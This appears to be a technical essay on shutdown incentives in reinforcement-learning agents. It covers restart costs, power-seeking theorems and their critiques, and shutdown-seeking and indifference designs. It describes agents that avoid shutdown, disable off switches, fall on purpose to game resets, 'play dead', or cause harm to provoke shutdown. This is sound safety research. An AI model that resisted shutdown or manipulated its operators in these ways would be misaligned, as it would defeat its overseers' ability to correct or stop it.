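The agent may also switch itself off after a lucky start. In the Chow–Robbins game, a classic example, a player flips a fair coin, stops at any time and receives the proportion of heads so far. The player is in the same situation as an agent that earns 1 or 0 with equal probability at each step and can switch itself off. *On the Sn/n-Problem* (2019) describes a position in this game by the current total and the number of flips.

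If the first flip is heads, the player should stop, because no proportion can exceed 1. Half of the agents playing this game would therefore shut down after one step, with a perfect average and a total reward of 1. Häggström and Wästlund (2012), in *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game*, calculated whether to stop in most positions up to 1,000 flips. The player should go on with two heads and one tail, but stop with five heads and three tails. When heads don't outnumber tails, going on is always better, since the proportion will return to one half sooner or later. The best strategy has an expected payoff of about 0.793, compared with 0.5 for never stopping.

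Even in this simple game, the exact stopping rule is hard to compute, because there is no last flip to work backwards from. Häggström and Wästlund bounded the value of continuing by imagining a player who knows every future flip. Their method left seven positions undecided, the first being 116 heads and 104 tails. *On the Sn/n-Problem* later showed that the player should stop in all seven. Elton (2022), in *Exact Solution to the Chow-Robbins Game for almost all n*, gives the exact rule for almost all numbers of flips.

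The high payoff doesn't mean that the agents collect reward any faster. For example, a simpler strategy is to stop if the first flip is heads, and otherwise to flip once more and stop. The proportion of heads is 1 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 0.625. But the expected number of heads is 0.75 and the expected number of flips is 1.5, a ratio of 0.5. If a thousand agents used this strategy, the mean of their lifetime averages would be about 0.625, while their total reward divided by their total steps would be about 0.5. The ratio of expected heads to expected flips is 0.5 for every stopping strategy with a finite expected number of flips.

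The two figures can lead to different choices. If the agent were offered a safe 0.6 per step instead, it would refuse the offer if it maximised the expected lifetime average, but accept if it maximised the ratio of expected reward to expected steps. Biologists who study foraging make the same distinction. According to *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, they often assume that animals should maximise the ratio of expectations, but the expected ratio may better describe what animals do.

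### Adding downtime and a restart

Now suppose that the agent restarts after each shutdown. It earns r per step for L steps, spends d steps off with zero reward, and pays a cost C to restart. One cycle takes L + d steps and brings in rL − C, so the long-run average reward is

(rL − C)/(L + d).

If the agent's lives vary in length, the formula still holds with the expected length in place of L, provided each life starts afresh under the same conditions. The result is a ratio of expectations, so an agent can't improve it just by stopping after a lucky start. For r = 1 and L = 10, the formula gives these values.

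| Downtime d | Restart cost C | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 20 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 990 | 0 | 0.01 |
| infinite | any finite cost | 0 |

The last row represents permanent shutdown. As d grows, the average goes to 0 for any L and C, which matches the gain of 0 found earlier.

Staying on forever averages r, which exceeds the average under repeated restarts by (rd + C)/(L + d). The agent therefore avoids shutdown if rd + C is positive, seeks it if rd + C is negative and is indifferent if it is zero. If restarts are instant and have no cost, the agent is indifferent at any constant reward. With r = −1, ten steps on, ten steps of downtime and no restart cost, the agent averages −0.5 instead of −1, so it seeks shutdown. A restart cost of 10 would make it indifferent. Adding a constant to the reward only while the agent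 is on changes r, so it affects the agent's preference only if there is some downtime.

Finite downtime also makes the agent care about when shutdown happens. With d = 10 and C = 0, extending its life from 10 steps to 100 raises its average reward from 0.5 to 0.91. The agent would accept a permanent cut of up to 0.45 in the reward it earns per step while on in exchange for that extension. When shutdown was permanent and certain, the same extension left the average at 0. Even a short downtime gives the agent a strong motive to remove the button. *Deep SPI* (2025) models the end of an episode as a visit to a reset state with zero reward. If that visit lasts one step and follows a 10-step life, the average is 10/11, and the agent would give up any finite one-off reward to raise it to 1 by removing the button.

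Lost progress has the same effect as downtime. If the agent earns nothing for the first five steps of each life while it sets up its work, its average is 0.5 at L = 10, even if restarts are instant and carry no penalty. A restart would set back an agent that has finished setting up, but not one that has just restarted. An agent stuck in a state where it earns 0.2 per step would gain from a restart if it could then earn 1.

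Random restarts also connect average reward with discounting. Suppose the agent restarts with probability 1 − γ after each step, with no penalty or downtime. An average life then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the expected total reward per life equals the discounted value, as it does with a constant shutdown hazard. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses this to show that the long-run average is 1 − γ times the discounted value. The earlier agent, which loses 1 per step for ten steps and then earns 1 per step forever, has a long-run average of 1 without restarts. With a 10% chance of a restart after each step, its average is about −0.3, because it keeps returning to the ten losing steps.

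### When the agent chooses the moment

In many tasks, rewards decline over the course of a life. Suppose they fall from 10 to 1 in steps of 1, and each restart takes two time steps. The agent gets its highest average reward per time step, 40/7 or about 5.7, by restarting after five steps, because the sixth reward would be 5, which is below that average. If a restart takes 20 steps, the agent should stay on for nine steps. If restarting is instant and carries no penalty, it should restart after every step.

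This is an instance of the marginal value theorem from foraging theory. As *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* describes it, an animal should take what is in front of it as long as that gives a higher rate of reward than the average elsewhere, after accounting for travel. The rule resembles the one for the lifetime average, but here the agent compares its next rewards with the average over all its lives instead of its average so far in this one.

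A designer may also want to reward the agent for finishing. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi et al., 2026) compares a robot that has to reach a goal once with one that collects a bonus each time it reaches the goal and then returns to the start. The first should take the path with the lowest cost, while the second should take the path that minimises (cost − bonus) / number of steps.

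Suppose the lowest-cost path costs 10 over ten steps, a shorter path costs 12 over four steps, and the robot can also circle forever at a cost of 0.1 per step. If the bonus is below 9, the second robot does best to circle forever. If the bonus is above about 13.3, it does best to take the shorter path, because it then collects the bonus more often. It takes the same path as the first robot only when the bonus is between these values. Georgiev and colleagues conclude more generally that the two problems share a solution only when the bonus lies within certain limits.

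### Reset costs in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers who train neural networks to maximise average reward can use restarts to avoid the zero average of a permanent shutdown. Hisaki and Ono (2024) do this in *RVI-SAC* with simulated robots that can fall. After a fall, their training program puts the robot back at the start, subtracts a "reset cost" from its reward and treats the run as unbroken. In the formula, d is 0 and C is the reset cost.

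They took this scheme from Zhang and Ross's *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021), which fixed the reset cost at 100. Zhang and Ross compared their average-reward algorithm with a discounted one on simulated running tasks. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, their algorithm scored about 50% higher than the discounted algorithm with its best discount factor when test runs lasted up to 1,000 steps, and about ten times as high when runs could last 10,000 steps. In ten long test runs, the average-reward robot never fell, while the median run of the discounted robot ended after about 450 steps. Both had trained with the same reset cost, so the cost alone doesn't explain the difference.

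Hisaki and Ono replace the fixed cost with a target frequency. The designer sets the highest acceptable rate of falls, which was one per 1,000 steps in their experiments. A separate network estimates the current rate, and the program raises the reset cost when the rate is above the target and lowers it when the rate is below. The designer therefore doesn't have to know how large the task's rewards are.

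Hisaki and Ono tested the method on six tasks with ten random seeds each. It matched or beat a leading discounted algorithm, SAC, at SAC's best discount factor in every task except HalfCheetah, a running task whose episodes never end early. On Ant, a four-legged robot, they also tried fixed reset costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500. A cost of 10 worked best and the others reduced performance, whereas Zhang and Ross found that the exact cost made little difference to their algorithm. The algorithms ranked similarly when Hisaki and Ono measured performance by the lifetime average, which is each run's reward divided by the number of steps the robot survived.

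Raising the penalty for falls makes sense for a robot that runs. But if an operator's off switch also ends episodes, the same program would raise the penalty for shutdown until shutdown became rare. The robot could make shutdown rarer by working better or by interfering with the switch, and the estimated rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

### When restarting pays

If a restart loses an agent little reward, the agent may learn to cause restarts. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, adapted SAC to run without episodes and trained it on Hopper, a one-legged robot. In most runs its average reward was higher than that of ordinary SAC, but it collected less than 1,000 reward between resets, about what the robot would get by standing still for a full episode. The robot had learned to dive forward, fall and let the program stand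 it up again, because diving is faster than hopping.

Suppose diving earns 4 per step for 50 steps before a shutdown, and hopping earns 3 per step forever. If restarts are instant and carry no penalty, diving has the higher average reward. A penalty of 50 per restart, or a downtime of about 17 steps, would make the two averages equal.

Farrahi and Mahmood subtracted 500 for each fall and removed the reward of 1 that Hopper normally gives for each step the robot stays up. Since restarts took no time, the robot earned that reward at almost every step whether it hopped or dived, so removing it barely affected which it chose. With these changes, the new version performed as well as ordinary SAC. They note that resetting a real robot takes time, during which it can't act, so frequent resets would lower its average reward.

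Wan and colleagues found the same trade-off across several algorithms. They trained robots either to maximise reward up to the next reset or to keep earning beyond it, with a penalty of 10 per reset. On Humanoid, SAC earned 6.2 per step with about one reset in 10,000 steps when trained the first way, and 8.0 per step with about 160 resets when trained the second way. The penalty for those 160 resets averaged only about 0.16 per step, so falling often was worthwhile.

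Raising the reset penalty usually made resets rarer. When the penalty rose from 1 to 100, SAC's resets on Humanoid fell from about 215 to 2 per 10,000 steps, and its reward before subtracting the penalty hardly changed. With another algorithm, PPO, resets fell from about 200 to 110, but that reward also fell, from 7.7 to 6.3 per step, so a designer can't assume that reducing resets will leave it unchanged.

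Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in these tasks, which shouldn't matter because restarts are instant. Three of the four algorithms then did worse on Humanoid than a robot moving at random. All four discount future reward, and at γ = 0.99 the offset adds 10,000 to the value of every state, so small errors in the network's estimates can hide the differences between good and bad actions. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward limited the drop in performance to about 8% or less.

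Restarts can also help an agent learn. On a task where a robot has to stand up from the floor, adding rare random resets roughly tripled SAC's advantage over random behaviour. Without resets, the robot often stayed in poor positions for long periods. Farrahi and Mahmood report that a robot arm learned much more slowly, or not at all, in most runs without a reset every 50 steps.

Wan and colleagues also gave the robots an extra action that set the probability of a reset at each step. Choosing this probability at random would have reset the robot about every second step, so they had to limit how much the algorithms experimented with it. The results were often similar to those with automatic resets, and PPO did better on HalfCheetah and Ant. But every algorithm did considerably worse on Humanoid, where a robot has to recognise when it can't recover from a fall and should reset. The weakest,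 DDPG, reset about 3,100 times in 10,000 steps and averaged a reward of 4.1 per step, compared with 6.1 when resets were automatic.

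## How many reward functions make shutdown optimal

Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions make it better to avoid shutdown if an agent maximises average reward and could stay forever in at least two states besides shutdown. Their proof lets the reward in the shutdown state vary like the reward in any other state. If the shutdown reward is instead fixed at zero, the share of reward functions that favour shutdown can be anything from none to all.

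### What "most" means

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting argument with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The game can end in three ways: a nearby ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. Suppose death has a reward of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so that dying is best. Death gets the 10 in only two of the six ways to assign these numbers to the three endings. In the other four, the player does better by staying alive.

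Each such rearrangement is a permutation of the reward function, and the set of all its permutations is the function's orbit. Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions favour A over B" to mean that in every orbit, at least as many permutations make A strictly better as make B strictly better. This is a weak sense of "most", because an even split satisfies it. Where they want a stronger result, they also prove that the reverse statement is false, which means that in at least one orbit more permutations favour A than favour B.

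The definition gives every permutation in an orbit the same weight, but Turner and colleagues point out that people may be more likely to specify some than others. The count becomes a statement about probability in one special case, when someone draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution. Permuting the states then doesn't change the distribution over reward functions, so A is at least as likely as B to be optimal.

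### From one-cycles to shutdown

Average reward depends only on where the agent ends up, so Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its recurrent state distribution, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state.

The paper's small example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can't come back. On the left, it can stay in one state forever or alternate between that state and another, where it can't stay. On the right, it can stay in either of two states or alternate between them. With shutdown, these options give six recurrent state distributions. Alternating on the right is never strictly better than staying in the better of the two states, so it doesn't affect the results.

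Theorem 6.13 gives two conditions under which most reward functions favour ending up in one set of recurrent state distributions, D, over another, D′. First, swapping certain pairs of states must turn D′ into a subset of D. Second, the distributions in D and D′ must share no states with any other distribution that could be uniquely best.

The proof takes any reward function that makes D′ better than D and swaps the rewards of the paired states, which makes D better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour D as favour D′. The reverse is false if D also contains an option outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function. In the small example, the right side contains a copy of the left side and one more option, so most reward functions favour going right over going left.

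Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single one-cycle. If the agent can reach at least one other one-cycle, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than the first. If it can also reach a third, it is false that most reward functions favour ending up in the first.

The corollary also applies to states other than shutdown, such as the centre of a room where a robot could idle forever. For most reward functions, the robot won't stay there, but it may well cross that spot on the way to somewhere else. An agent can never leave the shutdown state, so it can only end up elsewhere if it never enters. This is how Turner and colleagues get from "tends not to stay in any given one-cycle" to "tends to avoid shutdown".

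They apply the result to the full game of Pac-Man, at a moment when going left would get the player killed by a ghost. Going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings, so most reward functions make it better not to go left. However, the "game over" state shows the final position of the board, so dying now and dying later are different states. Turner and Tadepalli describe the agent as avoiding immediate death in order to reach some later terminal state. The same would be true of an off switch in a model that distinguished being off with the work half done from being off with it finished. Most reward functions would then favour avoiding any particular shutdown, but they might still favour being shut down at some point.

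Turner and colleagues also call shutdown avoidance "power-seeking", in a technical sense. A state's power is roughly the reward per step that an agent can get from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state in the small example has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets only that state's reward. Each state on the right has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random rewards.

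The action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions. In one example, it has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal, because it is usually a detour.

### A varying reward or a fixed zero

Suppose an average-reward agent can end up only in shutdown or in one of n other one-cycles. It picks whichever has the highest reward, so the probability that it picks shutdown depends on the distribution the rewards are drawn from.

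| Reward in the shutdown state | Rewards in the other one-cycles | Probability that shutdown is optimal | n = 3 | n = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the others | Independent, same continuous distribution | 1/(n + 1) | 25% | 10% |
| Fixed at 0 | Independent, continuous, symmetric about 0 | 1/2ⁿ | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| Fixed at 0 | All positive | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed at 0 | All negative | 1 | 100% | 100% |

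In the first row, each of the n + 1 rewards is equally likely to be the highest. In the second, shutdown is best only if all n other rewards are negative, and each is negative with probability 1/2. In the last two rows, the number of other one-cycles makes no difference.

With nine alternatives, fixing the shutdown reward at zero makes shutdown about 50 times less likely to be optimal (second row versus first). This is because a shutdown reward that varies is sometimes very high, while zero is always the midpoint of the symmetric reward distribution.

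If each of the n other rewards is positive with probability q, independently of the rest, shutdown is optimal with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1, this is 73% with three alternatives, 39% with nine and less than 0.01% with a hundred. Here too, adding alternatives makes shutdown less likely to be optimal, provided each has some chance of a positive reward.

A reward offset has no effect in the first row if it also applies to the shutdown state. Among the other rows, a large enough negative offset can turn the third into the fourth.

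Corollary 6.14 remains true in all four cases, but it also covers reward functions that give shutdown a nonzero reward. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 0 and three other one-cycles have rewards of −1, −2 and −3. Shutdown keeps its reward of 0 in six of the 24 permutations of these rewards, and all six favour shutdown because 0 is the highest reward. The other 18 favour avoiding shutdown, which is consistent with the corollary.

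If the other rewards are 1, 2 and 3 instead, avoiding shutdown is again optimal in 18 of the 24 permutations, but these now include all six in which shutdown has a reward of zero. If shutdown's reward is fixed at zero, permuting the other three never changes whether the highest of them is above zero.

Whether the reward for shutdown should vary depends on what the reward represents. If it represents a goal about the world, such as having a forest grow, the world after shutdown can be good or bad by that standard, so the shutdown reward need not be zero. If it represents a signal the agent receives only while running, zero is the natural choice. The theorem is a better fit for agents with goals about the world.

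The table doesn't change if staying on carries some risk. Suppose an agent heading for a given one-cycle ends up shut down with probability h < 1. By the gain formula, its average reward is a weighted average of the reward for being off and the reward in the one-cycle. This average exceeds the reward for being off exactly when the reward in the one-cycle does.

Discounting can change the figures, because a discounting agent also cares about the states it passes through. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next state. The small example has three possible next states, so if all rewards come from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/3. With average reward and uniformly distributed rewards, the probability is about 24%. Turner and colleagues have a version of their result that holds at every discount factor, but it requires symmetries that they call hard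 to satisfy. For γ close to 1, they only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

### Counting states in Dreamland

If the result depends this much on the number of states, adding states to the model can change it. Thorstad adds Dreamland, a network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Every state in Dreamland leads directly to every other. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or on the right, so most reward functions favour entering it.

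Suppose the agent can stay in any of 97 Dreamland states or in three one-cycles elsewhere, and that all 100 rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution. The probability that ending up in Dreamland is optimal is then 97%. If a single shutdown state replaced Dreamland, the probability that shutdown is optimal would be 25%.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If one accepts that agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, designers can easily remove the threat by teaching their agents about Dreamland and making its states stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. Alternatively, one could reply that a sophisticated agent would realise that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, and would value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it gives up the assumption the original argument relied on, since an agent that treats a thousand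 similar states as one may treat one-cycles outside Dreamland in the same way.

The reply is right about Dreamland, but we can still count kinds of outcome instead of states. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this for Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects treasure. They consider rewards that depend only on which items the player holds at the end, and they permute the values of the four kinds of item instead of the rewards of individual screens. If the reward depends on features like these and all 97 Dreamland states have the same features, they share a single reward and the probability falls back to 25%. The probability then depends on which features the agent cares about, which can't be determined from the theorem.

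### Permutations and actual agents

An agent maximises its own reward function, not permutations of it. Thorstad illustrates this with the eight-state example. He assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the two states on the left that the agent can alternate between, 1 to each of the two final states on the right, and 0 to the other three states. An agent with these rewards shuts down, regardless of how shutdown ranks when the rewards are rearranged. There are 1,680 distinct arrangements. Under average reward, shutdown is the unique best outcome in 321 of them, ties for best in 149 and is worse than another outcome in 1,210.

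Thorstad doubts that the other 1,679 arrangements were ever realistic possibilities for the agent. This is his reply to the possible objection that the agent was lucky, since a slightly different design or training environment might have given it one of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think these values could easily have been reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but it hardly affects the chance that he will commit a crime.

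In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

Suppose a designer has a 90% chance of producing an agent that favours shutdown when it should, and otherwise produces a random permutation. With nine other one-cycles, the agent favours shutdown with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91%. The counting argument applies only to the 10% of cases where the design fails, where it gives a reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown. The overall probability depends more on how often designs fail, which the counting argument does not address.

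Turner and Tadepalli address another objection, that real agents aren't optimal. They show that the decision procedure only has to be retargetable, which means roughly that permuting its inputs can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Their examples include a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only if the number is 1. If every input that leads to shutdown has n permutations that lead elsewhere, and these are all distinct, then at least n times as many inputs avoid shutdown as lead to it. At most 1/(n + 1) of the inputs therefore lead to shutdown, which matches the first row of the table.

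The result doesn't apply to a procedure that always makes the same choice, or to a learning algorithm too weak to find the alternatives. DQN, for example, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and no choice of reward for the game's items can change that. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, and so more prone to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues assume a finite, fully observable process and an optimal agent, and they caution that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. In a forum post about a later paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner calls the focus on optimal policies "a red herring for alignment" and says that the first paper wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent optimises. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as an open question whether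 the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost. Tests of language models have found resistance to shutdown in some settings, but they don't test the theorems, because nobody knows what criterion such models optimise, if any.

An agent that avoids shutdown is not necessarily a danger to humanity. Thorstad notes that power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is just the ability to achieve goals, which is as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales as to one that wants to rule the world.

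### Goals that fit the training data

Training rules out many reward functions, so counting only those that remain would be more informative. Krakovna and Kramár do this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent learns a goal during training, and they model this goal as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

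Such goals can lead to different behavior later. In the video game CoinRun, agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit this training. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramár then place the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. In training, it never visited the shutdown state or any other state it can now reach. Krakovna and Kramár assume that no reward is negative and that the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it collects that reward at every step.

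Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward of a state that the agent could keep revisiting can turn a goal that makes shutdown optimal into one that makes carrying on optimal. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent could shut down and earn 10 once, or move straight to a one-cycle that earns 0.5 per step. Carrying on is worth 5, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutting down earns 0.5 and carrying on is worth 100, so the agent carries on. Because the swap changes only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training, Krakovna and Kramár conclude that the new goal also fits the training data.

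The swap is guaranteed to work if the agent's expected discounted number of visits to the other state is greater than 1. For a one-cycle the agent enters on the tenth step, this number is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 if γ is above about 0.82. As γ approaches 1, every state the agent can reach and keep revisiting eventually meets the condition.

If n states meet this condition, each goal that favours shutdown has n distinct counterparts that favour carrying on. Krakovna and Kramár conclude that n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 75% for n = 3 and 90% for n = 9. If the agent is equally likely to learn any of these goals, this is also the probability that it will avoid shutdown.

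The assumption that no reward is negative is essential. Suppose shutting down earns −1 once and the one-cycle earns −2 per step. At γ = 0.9, carrying on is worth −20, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down earns −2 and carrying on earns −1 per step, which is worth −10, so the agent still shuts down. Training on runs of equal length often leaves the reward offset undetermined, so it may not determine whether this assumption holds.

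It also matters that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose it instead received 9 per step for being off, or 10 per step in a one-cycle that takes one step longer to reach, with no reward on the way. At γ = 0.8, being off is worth 45 on arrival and staying on is worth 40. Swapping the two per-step rewards changes these values to 50 and 36, so the agent prefers shutdown in both cases.

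The proof also seems to need the assumption that the agent couldn't have reached the unvisited states from its training states. Otherwise, moving a high reward to one of them might make its behaviour in training suboptimal, at least if "optimal" takes later rewards into account. The new goal would then no longer fit the training data. Krakovna and Kramár assume only that the agent can't get from the new state back to its training states.

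### Whether those goals are equally likely

Thorstad accepts the swap argument but rejects the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn every goal that fits its training. He imagines someone who has never seen an albino snake and finds a pet one unattended. The person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children. If every set of values consistent with past experience were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with each additional bad option. But most people would walk away, because they apply what they have learned about theft and cruelty to albino snakes.

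He argues that the same is true of today's leading AI systems. They learn to represent general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. A model that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations will probably also do so in many unfamiliar ones.

This is a strong objection to the figure of n/(n + 1). Krakovna and Kramár list the random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions, along with the large gap between training and the new situation, and they invite others to relax them. But the swap argument still works if some goals are somewhat more likely than others. If a goal that favours shutdown is at most k times as likely as each of its n counterparts, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + k). For n = 9, this minimum is 90% if k = 1, 50% if k = 9 and about 8% if k = 100.

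The disagreement is therefore about how strongly training favours goals that accept shutdown over counterparts that fit the same data. CoinRun shows that k can be small when training never separates two goals. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that broader training makes them rarer. His argument is strongest where training has included something like the new situation. He agrees that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and that adding more would make agents safer. Adding more would raise k in the bound.

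## Designing agents that are indifferent to shutdown or seek it

A designer can make an agent seek shutdown by giving it negative rewards, or make it indifferent by giving it a reward at shutdown equal to the reward it loses. An agent that seeks shutdown may misbehave to provoke it, and the second method fails if the shutdown reward is even slightly wrong. A newer approach trains the agent to have no preference between runs of different lengths. This tolerates larger errors, but the agent won't make an effort to extend its run even when more time would help it do its job.

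### Agents that seek shutdown

Martin and colleagues suggest using their result about negative rewards as a tripwire, a safeguard that stops a system when it becomes dangerous. Other tripwires require the designer to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around it. An agent with only negative rewards needs no such condition because it has a reason to shut itself down as soon as it can. Martin and colleagues expect it to do so once it is competent enough, instead of continuing to improve itself.

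Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers could implement this goal with reinforcement learning, that it would avoid some of the dangerous subgoals that other goals lead to, and that it would create tripwires for monitoring dangerous capabilities.

With discounting, the two proposals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 loses 1 per step and shuts down after n steps. Its discounted reward is −10 + 10γⁿ. A second agent with the same γ earns nothing while on and receives 10 on shutdown, so its discounted reward is 10γⁿ. The two values always differ by 10, so both agents make the same choices. Without discounting, the first agent still gets more reward by shutting down sooner, but the second receives 10 whenever it shuts down.

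An agent that seeks shutdown does useful work only if it can't easily switch itself off. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests either giving the agent a secondary objective to pursue if it fails to get shut down, or promising to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job. An agent too weak to reach its off switch then does best by working, while a more capable one shuts itself down.

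Suppose shutdown gives a single reward of 20, work earns 1 per step, and γ is 0.9. Working forever is then worth 10. If the agent can reach its off switch by spending m steps without working, that plan is worth 20 × 0.9ᵐ, which exceeds 10 only when m is at most 6. The agent therefore shuts itself down if it knows a way to do so within six steps, and otherwise keeps working. The designer has to choose the shutdown reward to suit the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, working forever is worth 100, so the agent wouldn't give it up for a reward of 20 even if it could switch off immediately.

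### Provoking shutdown

People tend to switch off systems that misbehave, which gives a shutdown-seeking agent a reason to misbehave. Suppose Conitzer's agent has been promised shutdown after a job that takes five steps. With a shutdown reward of 20 and no reward for the work, the job is worth 20 × 0.9⁵, or 11.8. Alarming its operators into switching it off after two steps would be worth 20 × 0.9², or 16.2.

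Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that an advanced agent could hasten its own shutdown by, for example, deliberately behaving badly. Conitzer gives the extreme case of an AI that shuts itself down by blowing up the world. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

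An agent that seeks shutdown may also have a reason to cause harm, since more serious harm may get it shut down sooner. Suppose an agent loses 1 per step at γ = 0.9, and its operators shut it down after each step with probability 0.1 if it behaves well, 0.5 if it causes minor harm and 0.99 if it causes serious harm. The discounted values of these policies are −5.26, −1.82 and −1.01, so the agent does best by causing serious harm. Under long-run average reward, all three policies lead to certain shutdown and have a gain of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. But if good behaviour left even a 1% chance of never being shut down, the agent would prefer to cause harm.

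An agent that seeks shutdown would have no need to cause trouble if it had an off switch it could use harmlessly, but it would use the switch at once and do no work. To make it work, the designer has to ensure that working leads to shutdown faster than anything else the agent can do, including causing trouble. That becomes harder to guarantee as the agent becomes more capable. Nate Soares and colleagues raised a closely related objection in 2015, that such AIs would manipulate people into shutting them down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this objection.

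An agent meant to seek shutdown may also fail to shut down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that treats progress towards shutdown as rewarding in itself. Suppose it receives 1 for shutting down and has learned to value each step towards the off switch at 0.5. If it can step towards the switch and back again forever, then at γ = 0.9 doing so is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.6. This is more than it gets from shutting down, so it stays on, like the imitation-learning agents that circled near their goal instead of finishing.

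### Shutdown-seeking in a changed environment

An agent that reliably shuts down in testing may meet a slightly different environment in use. Gunter and colleagues study how much difference this can make. They start with a process in which every policy whose value is within ε of the optimum reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. The two-state example with r = −1 and γ = 0.9 has this property. If a policy switches off with a fixed probability at each step and its value is within 5 of the optimum, it stays on for fewer than ten steps on average.

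The next result covers changes to the process itself, including its states, rewards and transition probabilities. A bisimulation metric measures the change, counting two states as close if each action gives a similar reward in both and leads to similar states. If the change is small enough, and no unsafe state is too close to a safe one, every policy within ε/2 of the new optimum reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average.

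The requirement about similar states is essential. In Gunter and colleagues' counterexample, every action that used to lead to shutdown leads instead to an imitation of it, a state that is almost the same except that the agent has a tiny chance of leaving at each step. The new process can be arbitrarily close to the old one by their measure, but no near-optimal policy ever reaches real shutdown. An optimal agent waits in the imitation state until it can leave, a behavior they call "playing dead". It leaves because it can earn positive reward elsewhere. If all rewards outside the imitation state were negative, it would do better to stay.

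Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes their theorem allows may be too small to matter in practice, and that the metric takes a lot of computation for large processes. They prove a second result for fixed policies, such as a language model whose inputs in use differ slightly from those in testing. This result limits how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as the inputs change, but the permitted changes may again be very small. The first result also assumes a known reward function, so it doesn't help if the agent has learned a different goal from the one its designers intended.

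### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Another approach leaves the agent's ordinary rewards unchanged and, on shutdown, gives it a reward equal to what it would otherwise have expected to receive. Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describes a general version for an agent that switches from one reward function to another at a set time. At the switch, the agent receives a one-off corrective reward equal to the value it could have expected under the old function minus the value it expects under the new one. If the new function gives zero for being off, the correction is the full expected value under the old function, which is 10 at r = 1 and γ = 0.9.

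An attraction of the method is that nobody has to understand the original reward function in detail, because the correction comes from the agent's own estimate of its value. But the amount has to be exactly right. Suppose someone switches the agent off with probability p = 0.1 after each step, and the agent then receives a payment C at the start of the next step. The value V of being on satisfies V = r + γ[pC + (1 − p)V], which gives

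V = (r + γpC)/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With the button disabled, being on is worth 10. The table shows how the payment affects what the agent would do about the button.

| Payment on shutdown | Value with the button working | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | Give up as much as 4.74 to disable the button |
| 9 | 9.53 | Give up as much as 0.47 to disable it |
| 9.9 | 9.95 | Give up as much as 0.05 to disable it |
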